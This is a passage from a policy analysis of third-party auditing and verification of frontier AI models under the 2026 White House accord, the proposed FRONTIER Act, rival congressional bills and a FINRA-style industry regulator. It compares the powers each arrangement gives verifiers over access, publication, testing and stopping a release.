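Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 for a review that ended in 2028. The standards that the auditor is supposed to check may also come a month after the contract, so the company could fit them to what it already does. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must cover.

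The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries Reuters' account of the meeting, does not name any auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to count evaluators they already work with, because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". It is unclear whether an unpaid evaluator such as METR would count as "hired". Accenture would meet the deadline more easily, but it is less independent.

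President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not law, and it includes no way to hold a company liable for breaking it. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish companies that failed to comply, though he also thought companies could not just ignore such promises while calls for regulation were growing. American consumer law also gives the promises some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers. A developer could be in serious trouble if it advertised that it had passed an audit that never took place, but it would probably suffer only some bad publicity if it openly missed the deadline.

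### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

The most detailed federal plans for outside verification are in *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. As the California committee describes it, the draft would require each large frontier developer to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and it would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. It would therefore have more influence over the test than an Illinois auditor.

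The IVO could not order a developer to do anything. It would report to a federal center for AI standards, which could refer problems to the attorney general or another agency and could suspend or revoke an IVO's license. But the developer would choose among the licensed IVOs and could presumably switch, so it could still look for a lenient one.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Obernolte's office, it would apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, and it would require independent assessments of them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

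According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and deliberate violations would be a crime. In the earlier example of a model worth $900 million to its developer, 90 days of maximum fines for a single violation would wipe out the profit.

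An evaluator could strongly influence the secretary's decision, especially if it were embedded in the company and knew the model in detail. A developer that expected the secretary to follow the evaluator's advice would take that advice seriously. But the evaluator could not require the secretary to act. A secretary who disagreed, or who did not want a fight with a large company, could leave the model on sale.

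The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government by making its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill might not prevent another withdrawal like the one in June, because an official could argue that an export control order rested on different grounds.

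There are two strong objections to the bill:

- **Secrecy.** Assessment reports would be exempt from public records requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The reply is that the regulator would get unredacted copies, and developers might be more open with assessors if they did not expect competitors to read the results. This would help the regulator but make it hard for customers, insurers or rival evaluators to put pressure on a developer.
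- **State laws.** The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Its supporters prefer one national system to many different ones. But if Congress later weakened the national system, states could not easily replace it. The June draft raised a similar worry, since DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

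Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 and no later action. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of that month Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse.

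The main rivals to Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would give private verifiers a smaller role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy program before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government testers would then do the main job that Obernolte and Trahan would leave to private assessors. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that also includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

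In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for an FAA-like regulator that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The policy framework that Anthropic released with Amodei's essay would give evaluators strong rights to publish. They would publicly review each developer's risk report, comment on whether its redactions were appropriate, and withhold only confidential information. But that exception could be large, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's work in November showed.

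### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through fees.

A similar body for AI would avoid some of the problems of issuer-pays auditing. If every developer paid into one fund, no company could threaten to take its fees to a more lenient auditor. The body could also pay well enough to hire people who understand frontier models.

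Critics fear that developers would control any body they paid for. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders through Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. Elon Musk made a similar point when he called the White House accord, which his company xAI signed, "grading each other's homework".

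Federal law makes FINRA more than a club of brokers. The SEC must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties, and nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. An AI body that developers set up by themselves would have no regulator above it, and a developer facing expulsion could leave and keep selling its models.

FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. An AI oversight body would have a similar blind spot if it could examine models on sale but not those that companies use internally.

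The proposal is still at an early stage, and no law requires developers to join the kind of standards body their leaders were discussing in September.

### The five powers in the texts

The table compares two enacted laws, two voluntary agreements and the June federal draft, which describes the verifier's job more fully than the other proposals in Congress.

| Power | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code | White House accord | June federal draft |
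|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Whatever the client agrees to | Legal right to necessary materials | Access to the model for testing | Not specified | Unredacted records and staff |
| Publication without consent | None | Developer publishes a summary, and state officials can see the report | Reports go to the AI Office, but contracts limit what evaluators can publish | None | Federal center publishes only combined findings |
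| Setting the test | IVO proposes its own methods | Mostly the developer's own framework | Evaluator runs tests, but developer judges the risk | Developer writes the standards | IVO judges whether the framework is adequate |
| Stopping deployment | No | No | No, but the Commission can | No | No, but the center can refer a case for enforcement |
| Tenure | No | No | No | No | No |

Verifiers' access to evidence has improved the most. An Illinois auditor will be entitled to evidence that METR has had to negotiate for. None of these laws or pledges lets a private verifier stop a release or protects a verifier that a developer wants to replace.

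### Whether governments will share the power to stop a release

Governments have delegated this kind of power to private bodies before, in shipping, medical devices and aircraft, where there was far more inspection work than officials could do.

Frontier AI is different because only a few companies build the most capable models. If they released a total of 20 models a year, a government could itself decide whether to approve each one, even if it had to hire outsiders to run the tests. It also has strong reasons to want the final say. Officials see these models as a matter of national security, and voters would blame them for a disaster even if a private verifier had approved the model.

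American constitutional law also makes it harder to hand over this power completely. In November 2024, a federal appeals court considered FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, which would probably have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The court ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not have that power without prior government review. A private AI verifier that could take a model off the market under federal law would probably face the same challenge, unless an agency could review its decision quickly.

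There are still good arguments for sharing the power. Governments may lack the expertise to judge a new model, and a government that can withdraw a company's products can use that threat to punish a critic or help a competitor. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) notes that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Courts can therefore correct some abuses, but a company may lose a lot of business before it wins. If private verifiers used a published test, officials would find it harder to treat one developer worse than another without explaining why.

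A government could address these concerns and still keep the final decision. A legislature could require an automatic 30-day delay in a release after a failed evaluation, while a public agency decided whether to extend or cancel the delay. The verifier could then hold up releases repeatedly without a government order each time, which is the test of influence set out earlier. The agency's review would also reduce the constitutional problem. To stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, the agency would have to assign a verifier to each developer, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

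In September 2026, Germany, Canada and other governments, over 20 in all, signed a call to make testing of the most capable models compulsory and to have independent reviewers examine them, but the United States, Britain, China and France did not sign. An automatic delay would need the support of the countries that host the leading developers, but so far those countries have been more willing to let outsiders examine frontier models than to let them stop a release.
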